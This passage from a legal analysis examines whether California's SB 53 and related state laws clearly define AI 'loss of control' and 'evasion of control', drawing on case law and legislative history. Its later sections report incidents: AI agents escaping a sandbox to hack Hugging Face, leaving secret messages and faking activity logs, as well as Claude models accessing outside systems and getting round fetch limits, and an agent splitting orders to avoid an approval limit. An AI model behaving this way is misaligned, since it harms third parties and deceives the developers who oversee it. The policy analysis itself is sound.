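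| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, executive summary | The system departs so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes | Arguable: nobody could prevent the injury or undo it |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, introduction | As above, except that what the operator can no longer revert is the system, to an earlier safe state | Probably not: the system went back to normal |
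| AI Risk Evaluation Act (not enacted) | Among other things, the system behaves contrary to human instruction | Yes: it kept moving after the pause |

The RAND and *International AI Safety Report* definitions both set a high bar, and the second is higher. Bengio and colleagues expressly distinguish loss of control from the unwanted behaviour of current systems, and in February 2026 they judged that those systems posed no immediate risk of it. They also set aside "passive" cases, in which people gradually hand decisions over to AI by relying on it too much. Because their definition requires a system to be "outside of anyone's control", it doesn't cover a model that slips away from its developer and ends up working for a thief, though that model has plainly evaded its developer in SB 53's sense. If a court adopted the *International AI Safety Report* definition, SB 53's reporting entry for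 loss of control would hardly ever apply to an accident that hurt one person.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually. They list seven indicators, including deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and six warning levels, from 0 to 5. At level 2, isolated incidents occur in real use. At level 5, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures no longer work. Other researchers also treat loss of control as a matter of degree. This approach is sensible for tracking a trend, but it fits poorly with a legal deadline, which must run from a specific moment.

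Somani and colleagues write that no clear thresholds exist for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that governments agree on a shared definition with developers and consider mandatory incident reporting. California introduced mandatory reporting without such a shared definition.

The statutory phrase may still have a meaning. SB 53 pairs "loss of control" with bodily injury to a single person, which none of the expert definitions does. This suggests the legislature used the words in their everyday sense, in which a driver who skids for two seconds has lost control of the car. The instruction to construe the act liberally supports that reading, under which the developer must report the forklift accident. But a developer who follows the research literature would conclude in good faith that it doesn't have to.

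Some of the confusion comes from misreadings of the statute. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a summary for practitioners, describes reportable loss of control as including cases that cause "major property damage", but the statute clearly counts only death and bodily injury.

Uncertainty about a definition can affect a company's decisions even if nobody sues. Suppose a report costs $20,000 to prepare and the fine for missing a required one is $1 million. A company that cares only about money will report whenever it puts the chance of a fine above 2%. Now suppose that filing also creates a 1% chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit, because the report gives a plaintiff evidence. The expected cost of filing rises to $520,000, and the company won't report unless it puts the chance of a fine above 52%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how the same unclear rule can lead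 one company to report too much and another too little.

The practical complaint is much weaker when applied to planning. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated documents in 2025 on how they would manage risks from more capable models, mostly without any legal duty to do so. Most leading developers already test new models for abilities relevant to loss of control, such as evading a monitor. A company can work with a loose term when it chooses its own tests, but it has more difficulty when an outsider will later decide whether an accident was a "loss of control".

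### When vagueness makes a law void

The constitutional rule against vague laws comes from the guarantee of due process, which binds the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. The Supreme Court's usual starting point is *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), about an Illinois ordinance against noise that disturbed, or tended to disturb, a school in session. The Court gave two main reasons for striking down vague laws. People of ordinary intelligence need a fair chance to know what the law prohibits so that they can act accordingly, and officials need explicit standards so that police, judges and juries don't make policy case by case, with the risk of arbitrary enforcement.

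The Court still upheld the ordinance. "Tends to disturb" is loose, but the ordinance applied it to a particular place with a known routine, and a court could measure a disturbance by its effect on normal school activity. General words can therefore survive a vagueness challenge if their context makes their meaning clear.

*Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) sets out how strictly courts should review a law for vagueness. A village near Chicago required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. A shop called Flipside sued before the village had enforced the rule against it, and lost. Economic regulation faces a looser test, because businesses can be expected to read the law before they act and can often ask officials what it means. Courts also tolerate more uncertainty when the penalties are civil. A requirement that a person acted with a given state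 of mind (scienter) can help to save a law, because someone who must act knowingly to break it is less likely to do so by accident. The test is stricter if the law threatens constitutional rights such as free speech. Where no such rights are at stake, a business that attacks a whole law before enforcement (a facial challenge) has to show that the law is vague in all its applications.

The Supreme Court did hold a clause void for vagueness in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), after trying to make sense of it in four earlier cases. The federal statute imposed a minimum of 15 years in prison on people who possessed guns illegally after three convictions for violent felonies, and its definition of those felonies ended with a catch-all for any crime that "otherwise" involved a serious potential risk of injury. To apply the catch-all, judges had to ignore what the defendant had actually done,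 imagine the ordinary version of the crime, estimate how risky that was, and decide whether the risk was serious enough. The Court did not doubt the validity of laws that require a court to apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did.

In *Johnson*, the Court also rejected the idea that a vague clause is valid merely because some conduct clearly falls within it. That is hard to reconcile with *Hoffman Estates*, and courts have not settled how far it helps a company that challenges a civil regulation. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court extended *Johnson* to a deportation law, which is civil, but did so because deportation is so severe. A fine of up to $1 million for a company with revenue above $500 million is a much milder penalty.

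Andreessen Horowitz had briefly raised the constitutional point, writing that vague laws "may be unconstitutional", particularly if they carry criminal penalties. That warning had some force against SB 1047 because of the perjury certificate, but it has less against SB 53, whose penalties are civil.

Civil laws can still fail for vagueness. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a decision of March 12, 2026, on California's children's online privacy law. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that restrictions on the use of children's data were probably void for vagueness because they depended on phrases such as "materially detrimental", "well-being" and "best interests of children". California replied that family courts apply the "best interests" standard all the time. The judges rejected the comparison because a family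 court decides about one child on known facts, while the privacy law required companies to make predictions about children as a class. The law's scienter wording did not save it, since requiring a company to know that an act is harmful gives little protection if nobody can tell what counts as harm.

EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, argues in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that California could delete the vague terms and keep the substance of the restrictions. Deleting "control" from an evasion clause would be harder, because little of the clause's substance would remain.

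### SB 53's two autonomy clauses under the test

The clause on unsupervised conduct gives courts considerable guidance. California law defines murder, assault, extortion and theft, and judges have long applied those definitions. "Cyberattack" and "meaningful" are looser, but a court can look at who was watching the model, what they could see and whether they could have stepped in. *Johnson* did not disturb laws that call for this kind of judgment about real facts. The clause does require a court to imagine a human in the model's place, and it is hard to say what that human is supposed to have intended. But the conduct itself is real, whereas in *Johnson* the judges had to imagine the conduct too.

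The evasion clause is more vulnerable to this objection. It names no crime or state of mind, and its two key words each have several ordinary meanings and no technical meaning that experts agree on. Its main protection is the harm floor, which specifies how bad the harm must be but not what counts as evasion. Suppose a model sets drug doses for a chain of hospitals, a network fault stops a correction from reaching it, and 60 patients die. The deaths would clearly meet the harm floor. Malfunction seems a better description than evasion, but the clause leaves the question open.

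How much the vagueness matters depends on the duty. Under the planning duty, a large developer writes the framework that it must then follow, so a cautious company can state how it interprets "evading the control" and test for that. SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

A challenger's best argument against the planning duty combines *Johnson* with the children's privacy case. The developer has to estimate the risk of an event that has not happened, for a model with millions of users, and decide whether that risk is "material". This argument also applies to the unsupervised-conduct clause, since criminal courts, like family courts, judge individuals on known facts. It probably fails, though, because the estimate goes into a document the developer writes and does not decide anyone's punishment, as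 the estimate in *Johnson* did.

The separate reporting entry for "loss of control" is the provision most open to a vagueness challenge, because the phrase is undefined and the state can fine a large developer that guesses its meaning wrong. California's deadline runs from the developer's discovery of the incident, which works a little like scienter because a company need not report an accident it has never heard of. But a company can know everything about the forklift accident without knowing that it was a "loss of control", and after the Ninth Circuit's decision, knowing only the facts may do little to cure the vagueness.

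Even so, a facial challenge to the entry would probably fail, because the penalties are civil and the entry clearly covers some cases, such as a model that copies itself to servers its developer cannot shut down and then disables a hospital's ventilators. A developer fined for failing to report the forklift accident would have a much stronger argument, because it could challenge the law as applied to that event.

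### Why breadth alone rarely defeats a law, and how free speech changes that

A company usually cannot defeat an economic regulation by showing that it covers harmless cases. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting lenses into new frames without a prescription. The Court acknowledged that the requirement might be needless and wasteful in many cases, but left it to the legislature to weigh the advantages and disadvantages. By the same reasoning, a state may require a few unnecessary incident reports to receive the important ones.

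Overbreadth is a more powerful doctrine, but it belongs to free speech law. It lets people challenge a law because it would punish a substantial amount of other people's protected speech, even if the state may lawfully punish their own conduct. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Court noted that it had not recognised the doctrine outside the First Amendment. When the trade groups called SB 1047 "overbroad" in 2024, they therefore had a policy argument, and a constitutional one only if speech was involved.

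A state that makes companies publish information is compelling speech, and *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold 2026) sets out three levels of review that a court might apply. Under strict scrutiny, the default for laws that dictate what someone must say, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and laws rarely survive. Commercial speech gets intermediate review under *Central Hudson*, which requires a substantial interest and a law no more extensive than necessary. The mildest test, from *Zauderer*, applies to purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures. It requires only that the disclosure be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome, and most such disclosures survive.

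The choice of test could decide whether the breadth of an autonomy clause matters in court. Under *Central Hudson*, a developer could argue that an evasion clause makes it write about more risks than the state needs to hear about. *Lee Optical* would otherwise rule out that argument. The developer could also cite the disagreement among experts to argue that a required assessment of how likely its model is to escape control is controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts struck down compulsory cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientific debate over the risk made them controversial. Because speech would be at stake, courts would also apply a stricter vagueness test.

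Some precedents favour SB 53 and others count against it. Ninth Circuit judges have suggested that a state may require social media companies to disclose their existing moderation policies, and SB 53's framework is largely a company's account of its own practices. However, the same court blocked a requirement in the children's privacy law that businesses report on risks to children, because it made them "opine on" harmful content. SB 53 could raise the same problem because it prescribes the framework's topics, which centre on catastrophic risk. Incident reports are easier to defend because they describe events and go to a state office instead of the public.

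Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts instead of judgments and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of contested issues. Under an evasion clause, a developer might have to publish which controls its model got past in testing, and how often, without having to classify the result as a catastrophic risk.

### What courts have decided so far

No court appears to have ruled on a vagueness challenge to SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. The closest case concerns another California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the company argued that the act compelled speech, destroyed the value of trade secrets and was unconstitutionally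 vague.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the act while the case continued. On vagueness, as quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), he found the record "insufficiently developed" to conclude that xAI was likely to succeed. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* makes the stronger claim that he rejected the argument because the act's list of required details makes "high-level summary" clear enough. The order's own words are more reliable, and they leave the question open. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* also notes that he did not uphold the act, and only found that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief.

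If the wiki's account of the reasoning is right, that reasoning would help the unsupervised-conduct clause more than the evasion clause, because only the former has a list of crimes attached. The case also shows how hard it is to win by pointing to hypothetical difficulties. Mondaq notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries under AB 2013 without apparent trouble, so a court might well ask why xAI could not do the same.

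xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Transformer reports that a ruling on vagueness would probably threaten other AI laws less than a broad ruling on speech, which could reach SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. In MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the state's position is that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", because they help consumers to choose between models. That defence would be harder to use for SB 53, since few people choose a chatbot by reading its developer's plans for a catastrophe.

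The appeals court heard the case on November 18, 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. If they leave Judge Bernal's order in place, the vagueness claim will probably return to him, and xAI will need evidence of the disclosures it could not work out how to make.

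## The defence that the clauses are narrow when read whole

Defenders of these laws answer both objections by pointing out that an autonomy clause is one part of a longer definition, and that an event or risk counts only if it meets all the other conditions too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), whose staff analysed SB 53 in July and September, expected the bill's high harm threshold to capture "only the most dire situations". Even CalChamber, which opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it, conceded in July that the capabilities the bill listed were "only relevant to the extent they create catastrophic risk".

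### One agent failure, condition by condition

Suppose an agent buys supplies for a small manufacturer. It may spend up to $5,000 on an order, and a manager must approve anything larger. The factory needs $12,000 worth of steel, so the agent places three orders of $4,000 without approval. The steel arrives, and the manager notices a month later.

SB 53 binds only the company that trained the model, so neither the manufacturer nor the software firm that sold it the agent has any duty under the act. The San Francisco Public Press counted five companies above the act's revenue and computing thresholds when Newsom signed it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. If the agent runs on a frontier model from one of them, the failure meets the act's conditions on the developer and the model.

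It arguably meets the condition about conduct as well, because the agent got round a limit that its user had set. That looks like evasion of control but not theft, since the manufacturer received the steel it paid for.

The harm floor excludes this failure. Even if the whole $12,000 counted as a loss, it would have to be more than 83,000 times larger to reach the floor. Similar failures at other companies cannot be added together to reach it, because the harm must arise from a single incident. The July version of the bill also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", so a critic could have argued that 100,000 such purchases amounted to $1.2 billion in harm.

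When planning, the developer still has to consider whether a model that splits orders to avoid a spending limit could foreseeably do something similar inside a bank's payment system. If the risk is material, the developer's safety framework has to address it. Defenders can fairly reply that the law exists to make developers think about such risks.

The reporting question is simpler because nobody was hurt, nobody tampered with the model's weights, no catastrophe occurred, and the agent didn't deceive its developer. The developer can rule out a duty to report without deciding what "evading" or "loss of control" means. This also weakens the complaint about vagueness, because the undefined words matter only in the few cases that meet the other conditions.

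The steel purchase would have been harder to rule out under the RAISE Act's 2025 wording. No user asked the agent to split the order, so its conduct fits the phrase about autonomous behaviour, and the definition required no injury. A spokesman for Senator Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that it "could also include events that haven't yet led to harm". The incident still had to demonstrate an increased risk of critical harm, and the steel purchase probably fails that test, since it is little evidence of a model's capacity to kill a hundred people. But the developer would have had 72 hours to judge what the episode showed about the model, whereas under SB 53 it needs only to find out whether anyone was injured.

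### What the drafters changed after SB 1047

Supporters of SB 1047 had already complained that opponents were not reading the whole text. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed four provisions that critics had misdescribed: how sure developers had to be that a model was safe, what counted as perjury, which models needed a shutdown switch, and which developers the bill covered. Critics claimed, for instance, that developers had to "prove" that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe, when the bill at the time required only "reasonable assurance". Brookings also pointed out that a perjury conviction in California requires willfully stating something one knows to be false, so a wrong forecast of a model's behaviour would not qualify.

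None of the four concerned autonomy, and the defence was incomplete. Brookings accepted that the shutdown provision was ambiguous until the last round of amendments. Legislators also gave way on two of the points, replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard with hundreds of years of precedent, and the perjury penalty with ordinary civil liability for false documents. As a result, both complaints about safety certificates in Andreessen Horowitz's letter had lost most of their force before the bill reached the governor. Brookings expected the new standard to be less rigorous on safety but more legally certain.

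SB 53 went through a similar process. The table compares the final SB 1047 with two versions of SB 53, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set them out.

| Element | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, July 8, 2025 | SB 53, September 5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | "Limited human intervention" | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
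| Crimes | Any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Extortion, theft, any serious or violent felony | Murder, assault, extortion, theft |
| Evasion of control | Not in the definition | Evading the developer or user | Same |
| Harm floor | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 100 people or $1 billion, from one incident, scheme or course of conduct | More than 50 people or $1 billion, from a single incident |
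| Reportable autonomy | Unrequested behaviour that demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Loss of control that causes death, injury or property damage | Loss of control that causes death or injury |
| Reportable deception | Not listed | Deceiving the developer, outside a test for it | Same, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

Several of the September changes match industry complaints from July. CalChamber and its allies had objected that "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "dangerous capability" overlapped, and the drafters merged the third term into the first. The trade groups had also objected that ordinary software already fits phrases such as "assist in a cyberattack" and "limited human intervention". The September text covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful supervision. The groups had called it contradictory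 to list a single incident alongside a scheme or course of conduct, and the drafters kept only the single incident. The groups had also asked for exclusions for publicly available data and for contributions that were not material, and the drafters added both.

The excerpts of the September letter that the committee printed no longer object to the definition of catastrophic risk. They focus on small developers, modified models, trade secrets, whistleblowers and fines. This is decent evidence that the redraft met the earlier objections, although the unprinted parts may still raise them.

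The drafters changed only the name for the developer in the evasion clause, although it was the one autonomy clause that an opponent had singled out as unclear. Chamber of Progress had written in July that "the evasion of human control" was a highly abstract risk and that companies lacked "clear technical criteria" for it. The rest of its letter is less reliable about the bill, because it criticised a standard of "materially likely" harm and a computing-cost threshold of $100 million, neither of which appears in the July text that the committee analysed. But Chamber of Progress was right that the clause had no criteria, and the final act still has none.

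Not every change narrowed the bill. In July the committee proposed halving the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 and requiring developers to report the first time a model crossed one of their own danger thresholds. Only the lower casualty threshold survived. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had pressed Senator Wiener in a hearing on why the bill required 100 victims. His spokesman later explained to the San Francisco Public Press that "we had to pick a number".

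### Clarity or lobbying

Critics on the other side think these changes show the industry getting its way. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called SB 53 "watered-down", and KQED ran the headline *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The September analysis attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns".

The record does not show who wrote the edits. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics took part in discussions. Wiener's office confirmed that Anthropic gave technical help and that he held talks with TechNet, a trade group. Two weeks after the final amendments, Wiener could not recall many details, and his staff said they were "unable to answer" who had made individual changes. When the Public Press later asked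 for legislative records, the Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no communications with Wiener or his staff.

Lobbying and a wish for clarity can both explain the changes, so it is more useful to look at what each change did. A list of named crimes is clearer than "any serious or violent felony", and a single incident is easier to identify than a course of conduct. But the text did not become clearer when the requirement for independent audits was dropped, the maximum fine was cut from $10 million to $1 million, and developers were required to report stolen model weights only if somebody is hurt. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can train its safeguards away, so the theft matters before any injury.

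The reporting entry for loss of control belongs with these. The drafters narrowed it by removing the reference to property damage, but they still did not define the phrase. Defenders can reasonably cite the September text as proof of careful drafting on unsupervised conduct, but their case is weak on loss of control. The narrowing also had a drawback, since SB 53 did not require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

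The broadest phrase, about behaviour that no user requested, was gone from SB 53 by July 8, two months before the last-minute edits. That timing counts somewhat against the idea that lobbying removed it, but Wiener had asked AI companies for suggestions that summer, so industry may have had some influence even then. The link to lobbying is clearer in New York. According to the San Francisco Public Press, OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political committee with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, lobbied Governor Hochul to align the RAISE Act with SB 53. The phrase disappeared when New York adopted California's definitions.

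### Letting developers define the terms

Another defence is that SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe what they do. The committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers only to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer can therefore define "evading the control" in its own framework. In its letter of support, Anthropic likewise contrasted disclosure with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", and said the bill would formalise what Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did.

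Company documents partly support this. The committee's July analysis quotes Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. It also quotes an OpenAI report that the company's models were close to a threshold for helping novices make biological weapons. Both reports show that developers can set thresholds and publish the results, but neither threshold concerns a model's own conduct.

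The companies' frameworks are less settled on autonomy. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described a level of reasoning and stealth at which the company could no longer rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as subjects for research, without the formal thresholds it set for biology and cybersecurity. Developers were therefore able to write about these risks before any law required it. But the two companies sorted the risks differently, and both described what a model might be able to do, so neither category would help a lawyer decide whether a particular accident was a loss of control.

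Gounardes and Bores, the sponsors of New York's bill, cited similar evidence from Europe. In a joint statement, *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes, 2025), they noted that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow the EU's Code of Practice, and concluded that the claim that leading developers could not follow such rules "was always a lie".

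The signatures show that several of the largest developers were prepared to assess loss of control, which the code treats as a separate risk. But they show less than the statement claims, because the code's safety chapter applies only to providers of the most capable models. Many of the "dozens" therefore committed to little by signing, and Meta refused to sign. The statement also did not compare the two texts' definitions, so it leaves open whether the RAISE Act's wording on incidents was workable.

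A company that defines its own terms can choose ones that suit it. A developer might define evasion only as a model copying itself to an outside server, and then truthfully report that it found none. The July version of SB 53 would have required developers to describe their procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, independent auditors to record any place where a protocol was too unclear to determine whether the developer had complied. CalChamber objected to the level of detail, and the September version dropped both requirements. Illinois has since required audits, but California relies on readers to notice a convenient definition.

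*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the intended bargain as one in which the state trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. The report treats how detailed the frameworks should be as a choice California still has to make, more than a year after the act passed.

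### Open standards and precise rules

Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules and standards differ mainly in when the law gets its content. Lawmakers decide in advance what is forbidden when they write a rule, such as a speed limit, but leave a court or an official to decide afterwards when they write a standard, such as a duty to drive safely. A rule costs more to write, but a standard costs more each time someone has to apply it, because the people it binds need advice and the court has to work out the answer. Rules therefore suit conduct that is common and much the same each time, while standards, which are worded more loosely, suit events that are rare and varied.

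Suppose that a precise rule about AI incidents costs the state $2 million to write and $1,000 to apply to each event, while a loose standard costs $200,000 to write and $50,000 to apply. The standard is cheaper for up to 36 events. If AI changes enough that the state must rewrite the rule every year but can keep the standard, the standard is cheaper from the second year on in any year with 40 events or fewer. An outdated rule also misses things. A list of evasion methods from 2024 would probably not have included the URL shorteners that Claude used to get round its web-fetching limits.

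SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is a precise rule that illustrates the danger. The committee expected that more efficient training might make a dangerous model possible with less computing power, so the act has the state's Department of Technology recommend updates each year. But the department reviews only the definitions of frontier models and their developers, not those of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident".

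Kaplow's reasoning supports a standard for catastrophes, which are rare and unlikely to resemble one another, and a rule for everyday malfunctions of agents, which are common. Injuries that follow a loss of control are hard to classify because they may be rare now but could become routine as agents run more warehouses and clinics. Lawyers would then have to interpret an undefined phrase repeatedly. A standard also becomes clearer only as decisions accumulate, and SB 53 produces few decisions that developers can read. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services publishes only anonymised totals and summaries, starting in 2027.

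Critics can therefore fairly reply that the argument from self-definition helps only where the duty is to disclose. In the reporting section, the state's reading of "loss of control" decides whether a report was due. CalChamber asked the drafters to "eliminate vague triggers" for incident reports, to allow more time when the facts are unclear, and to give companies 60 days to correct a violation before any fine. A defender can answer that the injury requirement settles nearly every doubtful case, but it does not settle the case of the forklift that broke a worker's foot.

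An earlier version of SB 53 would have been more lenient toward that developer. Under the committee's July proposal, the fine for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody was at most $10,000, and a first offender could avoid it by filing the missing report within 30 days of a notice from the attorney general. The September version replaced the tiered penalties with a fine of up to $1 million, based on the severity of the violation, with no grace period. The change cut the maximum fine for the worst conduct by 90%, but it also removed the protection for a developer that misread an unclear phrase in good faith.

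## The opposite complaint that narrowed clauses miss real events

The conditions that exclude a factory's split steel orders from SB 53 can also exclude far more serious events. In July 2026, several hundred AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face's servers. A California official said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Some people who had fought for the law then argued that the compromise behind it had given up too much.

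### The breach and the state's answer

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) report that OpenAI was measuring how well agents could hack. The agents ran on two of its models, one of them unreleased, and the company had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, but they escaped, apparently to look for the answers to their test.

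IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13, and that the activity inside the company's systems lasted roughly two and a half days. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 1,200 agents found a message board where they could exchange notes, and that 700 joined the attack. The known damage was small by comparison. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and reported no effect on other customers' material. It had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

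At a hearing of two State Assembly committees on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither remark identifies which condition the hack failed to meet. The office receives the reports, but the attorney general enforces the act, and a court could read it differently.

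Several descriptions of the law from that summer were incomplete, which may have made the answer look more obvious than it was. The background paper for the hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described the reporting duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. KQED gave a similar summary, as did Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). All three left out deception of the developer, the only kind of critical safety incident that requires no harm. KQED added that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that exclusion applies only to the deception entry and covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception.

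### How the breach fares under the four kinds of incident

Arnold and Llerena analyzed the whole definition in July and found it "far from clear" that OpenAI had a duty to report. The table combines their analysis with inferences from the act's text.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Conditions met | Conditions failed or unclear | Whose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to, or theft or alteration of, model weights, causing death or injury | Makes no difference without an injury | Failed: nobody died or was hurt | Arnold and Llerena |
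| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Cyberattack that nobody directed; evasion of the developer's control | Failed: far below 50 casualties or $1 billion | Harm: Arnold and Llerena. Conduct: inference from the text |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | Loss of control, in the everyday sense | Failed: nobody died or was hurt | Harm: Arnold and Llerena. Control: inference from the text |
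| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | Arguably, outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception | Unclear: whether the agents deceived OpenAI, and whether the event demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Arnold and Llerena |

Deception is therefore the only entry open to argument. The evaluation was meant to measure hacking, so Arnold and Llerena think the exemption for tests arguably does not apply. They were less sure that the agents had deceived anyone. The agents may simply have used every available means to finish the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did.

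In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers monitor their agents largely by reading such logs, so the case for including deception in these definitions looks much stronger than it did in July.

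Arnold and Llerena expected the condition about increased catastrophic risk to be the hardest to satisfy. The breach injured nobody and cost little, so it was far from causing mass casualties, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible consequences of what its agents do. But unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control are two of the routes to catastrophe that SB 53 names, and the breach was an example of both. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). After publishing those words, OpenAI could hardly argue that the event revealed nothing about catastrophic risk.

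OpenAI could still argue that the risk had not *increased*. The act sets no baseline, and if OpenAI had already judged its models capable of such an attack, the breach only confirmed what it believed. On that reading, a developer that accurately forecasts a danger would have a weaker duty to tell the state when the forecast comes true, which is an odd result. Snow's answer is defensible, but the text of the deception entry does not settle the question.

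The 15-day deadline makes the problem worse. If it ran from OpenAI's announcement on July 21, it ended on August 5, about three weeks before METR's findings about the logs came out. OpenAI could have checked its own logs sooner, but Arnold and Llerena argue more generally that nobody can tell whether an event involved deception, or revealed a greater risk, without first investigating it. A duty to report should produce that information, but SB 53's fourth entry applies only to developers who already have it.

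The same event would raise the same doubts in New York and Illinois, which share California's definition.

### Three organisations and a health portal

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the infrastructure of three organisations. The models had reached the internet by accident, through a misconfigured test environment, according to the California State Assembly. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these events or similar ones at Meta.

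Like the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's incidents do not meet the harm conditions as written, since the published accounts mention no injury and no damage on the scale of the harm floor. They also fit the rest of the definition less well than that breach does. "Evading the control of its frontier developer" suggests getting past a barrier, but Anthropic had left the way open by mistake. The Assembly's paper describes nothing that resembles deceit either. The clause on unsupervised conduct fits better, because a model broke into other people's systems without anyone telling it to attack a real target. Even if a state dropped all the harm conditions and made every escape and deception reportable, it might therefore still not learn of a case like this. Arnold and Llerena accordingly propose that either loss of control or deception should be enough to trigger a report, but that neither should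 be required.

The Australian case involves a type of harm that SB 53 does not count. In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme (the date is from IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). The press reported the incident only in late September. SB 53 measures harm in deaths, injuries and property damage, so an agent could read a great many medical records without coming close to meeting any of the three harm-based entries. Whether the deception entry applies depends on the same argument about increased risk and on whether the agent hid its actions from OpenAI. No official finding covers the case, since Snow spoke six weeks before it became public.

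### What European authorities received

OpenAI notified European Union authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara. In California, OpenAI's home state, the office that collects incident reports had said that no report was due.

The contrast is real but easy to overstate. A notice does not prove that the law required one, and KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had also been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. Kara does not present the European rules as a model either. They do not require an independent investigation of an incident or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

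American officials could in principle still learn about an accident in San Francisco from European reports. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission and member states exchange confidential information with other countries that have signed a suitable agreement.

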